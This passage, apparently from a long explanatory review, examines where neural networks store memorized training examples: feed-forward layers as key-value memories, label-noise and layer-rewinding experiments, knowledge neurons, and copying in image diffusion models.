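# Where memorized content is stored inside neural networks

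## What it means to say where a network stores an example

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to bring the network's outputs on a set of training examples closer to the right ones. A useful network also does well on inputs outside that set, which researchers call generalization. But it can also reproduce individual training examples. An image classifier can learn a randomly assigned label for a single picture, and a language model can continue a paragraph of its training text word for word. A training example counts as memorized when the network gets it right only because training included it.

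Memorized text can expose private data or reproduce copyrighted work. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. An engineer could remove such text and leave the rest of the network unchanged if the text were stored in an identifiable part, but the concept of memorization does not imply that such a part exists. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) defines memorization as unusually high probability on specific training sequences, which is a property of the whole model, and adds that one typically cannot identify where or how a model stores them.

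### The parts of a network

A network computes in stages called layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by the layer's weights, applies a non-linear function and passes the new list on. Each entry in the new list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, and the responses of each filter form a channel. Studies of memorization usually treat a channel as a neuron.

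Most language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back in. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between token positions, while a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

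This additive design makes a stored example harder to locate. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the final prediction can depend directly on every layer's output.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A feed-forward layer does two multiplications. With *x* for the incoming vector, *W* and *V* for the two weight matrices, and σ for the non-linear function (in the simplest version it turns negative numbers into zero), the layer computes

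h = σ(Wx)

o = Vh = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … = Σ hᵢvᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the i-th column of *V*. Each neuron's row of *W* determines which inputs activate it, and the layer adds the neuron's output vector vᵢ to the stream in proportion to hᵢ. This resembles a table lookup, with the row of *W* as the key and vᵢ as the value. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the inventors of the transformer with pointing this out.

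Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values hold. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, they picked 160 neurons at random and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in those passages. They found at least one for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. The patterns were mostly superficial in lower layers, such as passages ending in the same word, and were more often topics in upper layers, such as television shows. The values matched the keys to some extent. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector scored highest was the next word of the neuron's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

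Because feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, this reading made them the obvious place to look for stored content. Later researchers searched them for "knowledge neurons" tied to single facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading. It writes the layer as the same sum and compares its neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split activations into readable features.

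However, this is a looser kind of memory than the name suggests, because the keys in the experiment matched patterns shared by many passages rather than a single passage. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The formula is also weak evidence that feed-forward layers in particular store examples. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples, and attention heads contain linear layers too. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) search for memorized text only among feed-forward neurons, and that restriction is an assumption.

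### Three kinds of memorized content

Images with random labels are the clearest case of memorization. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) typically gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label, then trained the network until it reproduced both the wrong and the correct labels. Nothing in a picture of a frog predicts the label "truck", so a network that outputs "truck" must have memorized that image's label.

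Atypical but correctly labelled images are less clear-cut, and here the researcher has to measure memorization. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the score of a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, trained with it] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without it]

If networks classify an odd photograph of a bicycle correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, its score is the difference, 0.8. Retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared those that had a given image with those that lacked it. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Leaving all of these out of training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points,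 while leaving out an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. Some harm is to be expected, because memorizing an unusual image helps a network classify similar ones, which memorizing a random label never does. The high-scoring images also included mislabelled pictures and outliers, so real data contain both examples that are useful to memorize and examples that are not.

The usual test for memorized text splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix. The researcher gives the model the prefix, has it repeatedly pick the most probable next token, and compares the output with the true suffix. In an example from *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), the prefix is "The patient name is" and the suffix is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." If the model produces "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom.", seven of ten tokens match, counting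 each word and the full stop as one token, so the score is 0.7. Only a score of 1 counts as verbatim recall. Real tests use longer passages, often with 32 tokens of prefix and 32 of suffix.

Whether a model reproduces a memorized text depends on the prompt. On a test set that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards duplicated text, the 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) added retrieved documents to the prompt and found that a core of sequences stayed extractable, while some others stopped being extractable and some became newly extractable. A model that doesn't reproduce a text from one prompt may therefore still store it, which matters for any later claim that the text has been removed.

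A model can also pass the test without having memorized the text. In the example, "lives in the" is a fair guess for any model of English. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to two models of similar size. The one that had trained on the text completed 40% of the sequences, while GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection, completed about 6%, mostly number series, repetitions and stock phrases.

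Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, turned this into a taxonomy. They sorted the sequences that Pythia, a family of open language models, had reproduced verbatim:

- Recite covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licences.
- Reconstruct covers predictable sequences, which repeat a phrase or count upwards ("181 182 183 …").
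- Recollect covers what is left: rare sequences with no such template, often legal or religious passages.

The largest model, with 12 billion weights, had about 1.57 million recited sequences, 55,000 reconstructed and 250,000 recollected. These are 84%, 3% and 13% of the total, though the paper gives 4.10% and 11.34% for the last two, which don't match its own counts. In the smallest model, 4.5% of the sequences were recollected.

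A model can reconstruct a sequence it has never seen, so Reconstruct is hardly memorization in the strict sense, and a search for storage that includes such sequences may find general machinery for continuing patterns. The evidence against Recollect is more direct. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined low-frequency sequences that a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model had apparently memorized, and attributed all of them to templates, uncounted near-copies or other predictable patterns. After seeing a new sequence exactly once, the model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026) trained image-style classifiers to identify the categories from attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. On the F1 score, which penalizes both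 misses and false alarms, the worst-recognized category reached only 64.7%. A simpler division into guessed, recalled and non-memorized text reached 89.0%. These classifiers used only attention, so feed-forward layers may still treat rare text differently, but Recollect looks doubtful as a separate mechanism.

### The tools

Gradient attribution uses the gradient of the loss (the measure of error), which also drives training. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and each training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. Maini and colleagues compute the gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled images separately to compare how strongly each group influences the weights in each layer during training. One can also take the derivative of the loss with respect to each neuron's activation in a finished network and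 rank neurons by it. This takes little compute, but it describes the effect of a very small change in activation, so it may not predict the effect of switching a neuron off, which is a larger change.

Ablation switches off part of a network by setting an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, so that the researcher can see what the network loses. In the formula above, setting hᵢ to zero drops the term hᵢvᵢ from the sum. The method is blunt because activations carry several kinds of information at once. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations also carry the information that the sentence is English and that it concerns a location. An ablation that destroys the answer "Rome" may have removed any of these.

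Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one state, such as the output of a single layer, with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state carries information about the landmark, because the two prompts differ in nothing else. Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

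To test a layer by rewinding its weights, Maini and colleagues saved the network after every pass through the training data. They then returned one layer of the finished network to a version from before the network had learned the random labels, and checked whether the network still produced them. If it does, the network does not need what that layer learned later to produce them. Rewinding may also disrupt ordinary processing, so in a second experiment they reset a layer to its starting weights and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen.

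All these methods are hard to check because nobody knows in advance where the network stores an example. One solution is to plant content in known weights. Chang and colleagues used sentences about things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected. For each sentence, they chose 1% or 0.1% of the output vectors vᵢ at random and trained only those until the model had nearly memorized the sentence. They could then test whether a localization method found those vectors. Ordinary training can change every weight, so a method that passes this test may not work on content memorized that way. Huang and colleagues control the data instead of the location. They continue training two copies of one model on the same text, but also give one copy some new sequences at regular intervals. Differences between the copies show the effect of those sequences. Other studies plant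 canaries, which are artificial and unpredictable strings, for the same purpose.

### Four questions in one

The place where a network stores an example can mean the weights that training changed to learn it, the parts needed to recall it, the parts sufficient to recall it, or the parts used for nothing else. People who hope to delete a memory tend to assume that these are all the same.

An invented network shows how they can differ. It has learned the sentence "The code for the green door is 7", and four of its neurons are involved. R is active for any question about a door code, and was before the network learned the sentence. A is active when R is active and the door is green, and it pushes the output towards 7. B does the same when the door is green or blue, since the blue door's code is also 7. B already responded to the blue door, and training extended it to the green one. N is active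 whenever the answer should be a digit, and it raises all ten digits equally. Training strengthened N a little, but the network would still answer 7 without it.

| Neuron | Did training on the sentence change it? | Does recall fail without it? | Can it bring recall about alone? | Does it serve nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | no | yes | no | no |
| A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
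| N | yes | no | no | no |

"Alone" here means patching one neuron's state from the green-door run into a run about a door with no known code. Comparing weights before and after training identifies A, B and N. Ablating one neuron at a time identifies R, which training on the sentence did not change. Patching identifies A and B, and only A is exclusive to the green door. An engineer who wants the network to forget only the green door's code cannot do so by removing these neurons. Removing A changes nothing, because B still produces the 7. Removing both A and B works but also removes the blue door's code, and removing R removes every door code.

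Real networks have such spare parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active when others fail, and cite a measurement in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation badly understated what the original part did. Different senses of "stored" have also led to different answers in a large model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a form of patching to find the layers of GPT-J that carried each of 652 facts, then tried to overwrite each fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. Choosing the layer that patching identified did not help. At the layer that editors normally use, the correlation between patching effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most others it was close to zero. The study tested facts such as the location of a city, not passages of text, but in both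 cases a successful edit shows where one can override a memory, which is different from what ablation or patching shows.

Researchers use different tools to locate memorized content, and they often mean different things by "where." Some hold that particular layers, usually the last few, do the memorizing. Others trace each memorized example to a few neurons spread across the layers. Others propose that memorizing and generalizing run on separate circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one computation. Researchers who study curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, look for memorization in directions of weight space that span multiple neurons. Huang and colleagues argue that verbatim text isn't stored in a separate place, because the model rebuilds it with the features it uses for language in general.

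## The view that particular layers do the memorizing

Experiments that reset or replaced layers have mostly failed to find memorized labels in a network's last layers, or in any single layer. Two earlier studies, both from 2021, had supported the guess that a network stores what is peculiar to one picture near its output, and one of them summed it up as "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". The guess is natural because the first layers of an image classifier usually respond to general features such as edges, and later layers to more specific ones.

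### Evidence for the late layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, asked how many layers a trained network needs before its answer for an image is settled. They classify the image at each layer with a nearest-neighbour vote, which finds the 30 training images with the most similar activations at that layer and takes their most common label. The prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and also does so at every later layer. If the network answers "truck" for a picture of a frog, and the votes at its five layers are frog, frog, deer, truck, truck, the prediction depth is 4.

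Prediction depth was small for typical pictures and large for mislabelled or visually confusing ones. Baldock and colleagues also trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) after randomizing 40% of the labels. The vote tended to place mislabelled images in their true class in the early layers and moved them to the random label only in later layers. During training, the network likewise gave these images their true labels first and learned the random ones afterwards.

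However, the vote is biased towards this result. A frog mislabelled as a truck still looks like other frogs, so most of its 30 neighbours will be frogs until some layer moves it close to the trucks. An early layer may detect the detail that the network uses to tell this frog from the rest, but the vote would not show this. The training procedure also affects the depth at which a label becomes readable. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss that does not reward confident answers and very small training steps, the network sorted its training images by class only in the last layers. A label can therefore become readable late even when the network hasn't had to memorize it.

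Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, used a geometric measure instead of a vote. They shuffled half the labels of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and trained VGG-16 until it had memorized them. At each layer, the activations of 50 images with the same label form a cloud of points. Now mark each cloud plus or minus at random and try to separate the plus clouds from the minus clouds with a flat boundary. The manifold capacity is

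α = P / N

where N is the number of dimensions and P is the largest number of clouds for which most such random divisions are still separable. Small, compact clouds give a high capacity. If the 50 images in a cloud have nothing in common, the capacity is close to its minimum, which is 2/50 = 0.04.

The images with shuffled labels can be grouped by those random labels or by their true ones. In the early layers, grouping them by random label gave a capacity near the minimum even at the end of training, and grouping them by true label gave the same result as for correctly labelled images. In the last few layers, the capacity for random labels rose sharply, while the capacity for true labels fell below its level earlier in training. This change was abrupt, and in another convolutional network, ResNet-18, it appeared only in the final two layers measured.

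Stephenson and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Rewinding only the last convolutional layer, and leaving the three layers after it unchanged, produced a network more than 90% as accurate on new images as the best version from earlier in training. This is the strongest evidence for the late-layer view, because it comes from changing the network rather than reading its activations. But accuracy on new images measures memorization only indirectly, since a network could classify new frogs correctly and still classify one particular training frog as a truck.

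Two other results in the same paper fit the view less well. The weights of early layers took longer to settle than those of late layers, and the gradients in early layers did not become small until well after the network had memorized the labels. Stephenson and colleagues also explain why memorization comes late in training. Near the starting weights, correctly labelled images of one class push the weights in similar directions, so their contributions add up. Images with shuffled labels push in unrelated directions and nearly cancel, and what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training images. But this applies to every layer, so it does not explain where the network memorizes.

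### Resetting layers one at a time

Maini and colleagues tested the late-layer view directly in two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN, usually with 10% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. In the two larger networks, each "layer" they tested was a block of several layers.

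Their first experiment, gradient accounting, compares two quantities for each layer l:

‖∇ₗ L(clean)‖ and ‖∇ₗ L(noisy)‖

L is the total loss on the correctly labelled or the mislabelled images, and ∇ₗ is its gradient with respect to the layer's weights. The bars stand for the length of that gradient, and dividing it by the square root of the number of weights makes large and small layers comparable. The gradient from the mislabelled images did not stand out in any layer, though it should have stood out in the last layers if they did the memorizing. In every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much as the correctly labelled nine-tenths, or about nine times as much per image.

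The gradients from the two groups also largely opposed each other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below −0.75 in every layer of ResNet-9 for most of the period in which the network learned the wrong labels. When two large gradients nearly cancel, the weights change much less than either gradient would suggest, so the gradient lengths alone don't show which layers ended up storing those labels.

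Rewinding tests the finished network instead. Stephenson and colleagues had reported its effect on new images, whereas Maini and colleagues measured whether the network still gave the mislabelled training images their wrong labels. The network had learned fewer than 20% of those labels before epoch 30, yet rewinding the final layers to a point before then had little effect on the wrong labels. The layers that did matter varied with the network and the data. In ResNet-50, the third block was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for mislabelled images also mattered for clean ones, so rewinding them may simply have damaged the network's ability to process images.

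The retraining experiment deals with this problem by resetting one layer and training it on clean images while the others stay frozen. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had been retrained without them. This can happen if the earlier layers already represent a frog mislabelled as a truck in much the same way as real trucks. A new last layer that learns to recognize trucks from clean examples will then label the frog a truck too.

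The test can show that a layer is redundant for the wrong labels, but it can't show that the layer is needed. If the wrong labels come back, the frozen layers must contain enough information to produce them, since the reset layer had no other source. The network can therefore do without whatever the original layer had learned about those labels. If the wrong labels don't come back, the frozen layers may still contain that information. Many settings of the reset layer's weights fit the clean images equally well, but only some pass on the frozen layers' information in a form that later layers can use, and retraining may end at a setting that doesn't. When Maini and colleagues retrained layer 5 on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% partway through and then ended below 10%. The peak shows that most of those labels were still recoverable from the other layers. By this reasoning,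 a layer that fails the test may still be redundant, so Maini and colleagues go too far when they describe layers 4 and 5 as important for mislabelled images.

A repeat of the experiment used atypical but correctly labelled images and retrained each layer on typical images alone. Every layer was redundant. Some of this redundancy may be ordinary generalization, because a layer that learns from typical bicycles can also help the network recognize an odd one.

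A successful test also doesn't show what would happen if two layers were reset together. Two layers could back each other up, as neurons A and B do in the green-door example, and resetting them one at a time would make both look unnecessary. The experiments therefore show that the last layer is not the only place that holds the wrong labels, but it may still hold some of them.

### Image encoders trained without labels

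Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled pictures. In a common method, the encoder learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one picture, such as two different crops. There is no wrong label to memorize here, so researchers need another measure. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, compare an encoder f that trained on a given picture with an encoder g that did not. With d for the average distance between the activations for two altered versions at some layer, the score of the picture at that layer is

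m = (d_g − d_f) / (d_g + d_f)

If the distance for a picture is 3 in g and 1 in f, the picture's score is 2/4 = 0.5. The layer's score is the average over many pictures.

In a ResNet-9 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the layer score rose steadily from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. For the 50 most memorized pictures, it rose from 0.144 to 0.817. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so its score includes what earlier layers contributed, and a rising score doesn't by itself support the late-layer view. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the increase from each layer to the next. This increase was between 0.027 and 0.034 at every convolutional layer and was largest at the sixth, so each of these layers added roughly the same amount.

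Depth still made some difference. For the 50 most memorized pictures, the increases were 0.076 to 0.094 up to the fifth layer and 0.098 to 0.120 after it. In a small vision transformer, the increase at the feed-forward layer doubled from 0.011 in the second block to 0.022 in the twelfth, while at the attention layer it rose only from 0.008 to 0.010. The most memorized pictures also differed between layers, which a single score per layer does not show. Layers 7 and 8 had 94 of their 100 most memorized pictures in common, while layers 1 and 8 had only 16.

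To check the scores, Wang and colleagues replaced layers of the encoder with the corresponding layers from an encoder trained on different pictures. Replacing the layers with the largest increases in score lowered classification accuracy most. This shows that these layers are useful, but not necessarily that they memorize. Adapting the sixth layer to a new dataset instead of the last layer raised accuracy only from 52.7% to 53.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

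They scored single units as well, where a unit is a neuron or a channel:

u = (a_max − a_rest) / (a_max + a_rest)

Here a_max is the unit's activation for the training picture that activates it most, and a_rest is its average activation over all other training pictures. A score of 1 means only one picture activates the unit. Scores were higher on average in deeper layers, but every layer, including the first, had high-scoring units. In a network of the same shape trained with labels, most units in the later layers responded to whole classes instead.

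*Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, applied the unit score to CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP's scores fell between those of self-supervised encoders and those of classifiers trained with labels. Its early units were less selective for single pictures than a self-supervised encoder's, and its late units were more selective than that encoder's but less selective than a classifier's. The paper takes this to mean that late units in such classifiers memorize individual pictures, whereas the 2024 paper described them as memorizing classes.

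The formula allows both descriptions. A unit might respond equally to all 100 pictures of one class and to none of the other 9,900 in the set. If a_max is 1, a_rest is then about 0.01 and the score is 0.98, although the unit does not distinguish any picture from the rest of its class. A high unit score alone therefore does not show that a unit has memorized a picture. The 2024 study compared the unit score with a similar score for whole classes, and that comparison is more informative.

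Wang and colleagues also concluded that CLIP memorizes more in its text encoder than in its image encoder, with average scores of 0.209 and 0.168. This evidence is weak because the altered versions were different captions for text and different crops for images, so the two scores may not be comparable. The paper also gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score elsewhere.

### In text, the depth depends on the task

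Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, carried the label-noise experiments over to text. They took four language models with 12 layers each and trained them further on 12 classification tasks, with wrong labels on 15% of the training texts. The tasks ranged from deciding whether one sentence follows from another to sorting news by topic. The study used four methods:

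- Retraining is Maini and colleagues' test, applied to one or more layers at a time.
- Swapping replaces layers with those of a twin model that learned the correct labels.
- Forgetting gradients measure how strongly each layer's weights would have to change for the model to lose the wrong labels.
- Probing trains a small classifier on each layer's activations to tell mislabelled texts from clean ones.

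Dankers and Titov first checked these methods in models where the task with wrong labels could change only two chosen layers, so they knew where the memorization had to be. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of those two layers first. Gradients and probes did so slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess. Dankers and Titov point out that the check favours swapping and retraining because, like those methods, it works with whole layers. Still, the result is a further reason not to rely on gradients alone, including those in Maini and colleagues' gradient accounting.

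In the ordinary models, where training could change every layer, no single layer was decisive. For most combinations of model and task, altering one layer removed the wrong label from fewer than 15% of the mislabelled texts. In the two tasks that the paper describes in detail, removing all the wrong labels required altering seven to ten of the twelve layers. Early layers mattered more on average, most clearly in tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but topic classification depended more on later layers. The order of the tasks was largely the same across the four models.

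To see why, Dankers and Titov followed the mislabelled texts through the layers. They computed the average activation of each class and placed every text on the line between the averages for its true class and its assigned class. The mislabelled texts moved gradually from their true class towards their assigned class. Replacing the bottom six layers with those of the twin model kept them near their true class in all tasks. Replacing the top six did so in only a few tasks, because in the others many texts had already passed the midpoint before those layers.

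Early layers can look more important than later ones even if every layer contributes equally. If the layers transform a text's representation step by step, changing an early layer gives the later layers the wrong input, while changing a late layer leaves most of the processing intact.

The average mislabelled text passed the midpoint in later layers on tasks where the model did better on held-out texts, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean that the two orders match exactly). The old slogan is thus partly right for tasks on which a model generalizes well. Some of the tasks with late crossings also had more than two labels, which could have explained the pattern, but most of the pattern remained when Dankers and Titov reduced these tasks to two labels.

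Memorization in text models is not always concentrated in the early layers either. In a larger model with 24 layers, the middle layers mattered most and the lowest ones much less. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied transformers that had memorized wrong answers to reasoning problems and found that, in one task, even random activations in the lower layers did only mild damage. For verbatim recall, however, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) places much of the learning in the lower layers of Pythia.

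### Why the studies give different answers

Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Nearest-neighbour votes, manifold capacity and the positions of texts between two classes show where a label becomes readable. Gradients show where training pushes on the weights, while rewinding, retraining and swapping show where a change does damage.

In a hypothetical four-layer network that has memorized the label "truck" for a picture of a frog with a white speck in one corner, the first layer detects the speck, the second combines it with the frog's shape, the third moves the picture's representation close to those of trucks, and the fourth outputs the class. A vote among the nearest pictures at each layer gives "truck" only from the third layer on, but training may have changed the weights of all four. If the first layer is made insensitive to the speck, the network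 classifies the picture as a frog again, whereas replacing the fourth layer with one trained on clean pictures changes nothing. It would be misleading to say that any one of these layers stores the label.

The two rewinding experiments are harder to reconcile. Stephenson and colleagues undid much of the harm of memorization by rewinding one late layer, while Maini and colleagues found that the wrong labels survived when they rewound late layers. The results may differ because the two groups measured different outcomes, or because they trained their networks differently. Stephenson and colleagues shuffled half the labels in a dataset with 100 classes and trained for up to 1,000 epochs, whereas Maini and colleagues typically changed a tenth of the labels in datasets with ten classes and trained for 50. A network may rely more on its late layers when it has many more random labels to fit. Settling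 this would require measuring both outcomes in the same network while varying the share of wrong labels. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found evidence against the late layers using a different intervention. They removed weight directions of low curvature and could separate memorized noise images from real ones in the first layer of a network but not in the last.

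The layer experiments also do not show whether each example is stored in a narrow location of its own, because they report averages over many examples. If every mislabelled text depended on exactly one of twelve layers, and the texts were spread evenly among them, altering any one layer would remove about 8% of the wrong labels. That is below the 15% maximum that Dankers and Titov observed for most of their models and tasks. They acknowledge that they did not examine individual examples. Maini and colleagues did, and found that switching off about five neurons, scattered over several layers, was usually enough to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image.

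## The view that a few neurons hold each memorized example

The main evidence that a few neurons hold each memorized example is that switching off a handful of neurons often stops a network from reproducing it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in experiments on image generators, different inputs brought back pictures that had supposedly been removed.

### Knowledge neurons

An influential version of the view concerns facts rather than single training examples. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin" in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in sentences. Each feed-forward neuron gets a score:

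Attr(i) = aᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(γaᵢ) dγ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its derivative. The method raises the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the resulting changes in probability. It repeats this for several wordings of the same fact and keeps the neurons that score highly on most of them.

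This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of the 36,864 in BERT's feed-forward layers. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, so much of what produces the answer must lie outside these neurons.

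The first of these two results also follows partly from how Dai and colleagues selected the neurons. The integral above equals P(aᵢ) − P(0), the probability that the correct answer loses when that one neuron is switched off, so they had already chosen neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

In a more informative test on web pages, the chosen neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first half. But the neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less to a sentence praising Dublin as a destination, so they may partly detect talk of capitals, much as neuron R in the green-door example detects any question about a door code. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average,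 and pairs with different relations shared almost none.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. It found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", so it located a rule of English as precisely as it had located facts. Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had little effect on which word the model ranked first. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. More importantly for the question of storage, the method finds neurons that favour a particular word in a particular context, and these need not be tied to any single training text. Even a fact like Ireland's capital appears in many texts.

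### Changing a wrong label

Random labels are a cleaner test. Maini and colleagues counted how many neurons they had to switch off before a network changed its answer for a given image. They ran this search in ResNet-9 on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. For each image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the loss on the image minus the average loss on a random batch of training images.
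2. Use the gradient of this difference to find the neuron whose removal should raise it most.
3. Set the activation of that neuron (or channel) to zero.
4. Repeat until the network gives the image a different label.

Mislabelled images needed an average of 5.1 neurons removed, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled images. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The chosen neurons were spread similarly over the layers for both groups. Accuracy on the other training images was also about 10 points higher after removing neurons for a mislabelled image than after doing so for a correctly labelled one. Maini and colleagues conclude that a few dispersed neurons are responsible for each memorized label.

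However, a label may be easy to change because its score is only slightly ahead of the next label's. This may be true of a frog mislabelled as a truck, since most of its features match "frog". Suppose "truck" leads by 2.5 points for this image and by 7.5 for an ordinary truck, and each neuron the search removes reduces the lead by 0.5. The frog's label would then change after about five removals and the truck's after about fifteen. These numbers are close to the real result, even though neither label in this example is more concentrated in particular neurons than the other.

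Maini and colleagues built two safeguards into the search. The subtraction in step 1 steers it away from neurons that the network needs for everything. Because gradient searches can often change a network's answer through tiny, meaningless adjustments, they also add random noise to the image five times and average the outputs, so a removal has to work on slightly different versions of the picture. They average the counts over 30 training runs as well, so the result does not depend on one network. These measures make the search less likely to succeed by accident or through general damage, but a weakly held label will still change after fewer removals than a firmly held one. The noise could even widen this gap if recognizing a memorized image depends on details that noise obscures.

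The difference in accuracy afterwards also has a simpler explanation. Removing sixteen channels should do more harm than removing five, even if the channels are equally specialized. A fairer test would compare mislabelled and clean images on which the network is equally confident, and measure the damage after removing the same number of channels.

Maini and colleagues also used the count to detect mislabelled images. A randomly chosen mislabelled image needed fewer removals than a randomly chosen clean one about 89% of the time. But a method based only on how early in training the network learned each image did almost as well, at 87%, so the count may be another measure of how hard an image was to learn.

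Even without these doubts, the experiment would show only which neurons the network's answer depends on. Removing five neurons can interrupt a computation that involves hundreds. Maini and colleagues showed that a training method called example-tied dropout can confine memorization to chosen neurons, but this does not mean that ordinary training does so.

### Neurons that trigger copied pictures

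The dispute is sharpest over image generators, where researchers have gone on to test whether the memory survives the removal. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and cleans it up in a series of steps, often 50. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a set of vectors called the text embedding. The denoising network reads this through cross-attention layers, which compute

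softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the text embedding, and d is a scaling constant. The first factor determines how much each token of the prompt contributes to each part of the picture, and V contains what each token contributes. The weights that compute V form the value layer, and a neuron here is one of that layer's outputs.

For some prompts, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces the same training picture from any starting noise. Researchers usually study a set of 500 such prompts. About 112 are verbatim, meaning the copy is almost perfect. The rest are template prompts, for which the model copies only part of a picture, such as its layout, and varies details like the pattern on a phone case. Researchers measure copying with a similarity score called SSCD and count anything above 0.7 as a copy.

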